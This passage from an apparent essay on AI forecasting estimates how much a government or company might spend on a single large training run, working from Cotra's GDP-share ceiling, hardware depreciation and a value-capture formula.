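The estimate may be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips when the government most wanted them, and buying so many would raise their price. Developers also need time for smaller trial runs before they can safely attempt a run hundreds of times larger than the last.

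Even a single run using all of this project's equipment would cost far less than the ceiling. Spending $244 billion a year for three years comes to $732 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, using all of it for 100 days costs about $40 billion, or 0.12 percent of today's GDP.

The same reasoning applies to Cotra's larger budget. Suppose a project spends the whole 5 percent of GDP on equipment with a life of L years and then uses all of it for one run that lasts T years. Before any return on capital, the run costs:

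- 5 percent × T ÷ L

If chips last five years, a 100-day run costs 0.27 percent of GDP and a 270-day run costs 0.74 percent. A run would reach 1 percent only if it used every chip for a full year, and Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months a poor use of money. For a developer that buys its own chips, 1 percent therefore looks more like an upper bound than a middle estimate, much as Shah thought. A developer that rented chips could spend more, but it would need temporary access to far more hardware than it could afford to buy.

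#### Estimating what a company would pay

Cotra wasn't firmly committed to using a share of national GDP. She considered using world output instead, but then wanted a lower percentage because she thought countries would coordinate less well than the institutions of a single nation. She kept national GDP mainly because it offered more precedents for comparison.

She also saw much room for a more detailed estimate of what one firm would spend. It would start from the value that a transformative model would add to the world economy, then estimate how much of that value the developer could keep as profit, and how large the leading firm would be by then. A forecaster could work backwards from these figures to the most that a rational firm should invest. A simple version, with an allowance for failure, is:

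- maximum investment = value created × share the developer keeps × chance of success

For example, if a model would create $20 trillion of value, its developer could keep a tenth of it, and the project had a one-in-four chance of success, the firm could justify spending up to $500 billion, or 1.5 percent of US GDP. If the developer could keep only a twentieth and the chance of success was one in ten, the maximum would fall to $100 billion. All three inputs are hard to know, so the result might be no more precise than Cotra's. But it would change with new evidence about AI profits, whereas the cost of the Moon landing will stay the same.

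Companies may spend more or less than such a calculation would justify. A wealthy owner might pay for a project out of curiosity or altruism. Cotra thought firms were more likely to spend too little, because they might be unable to raise the money. Anthropic's success in borrowing makes that constraint look weaker than it did in 2020, at least for equipment that lenders can take back. The calculation would also give a limit for the whole project, since a firm has to recover the cost of its experiments and staff as well as the final run.
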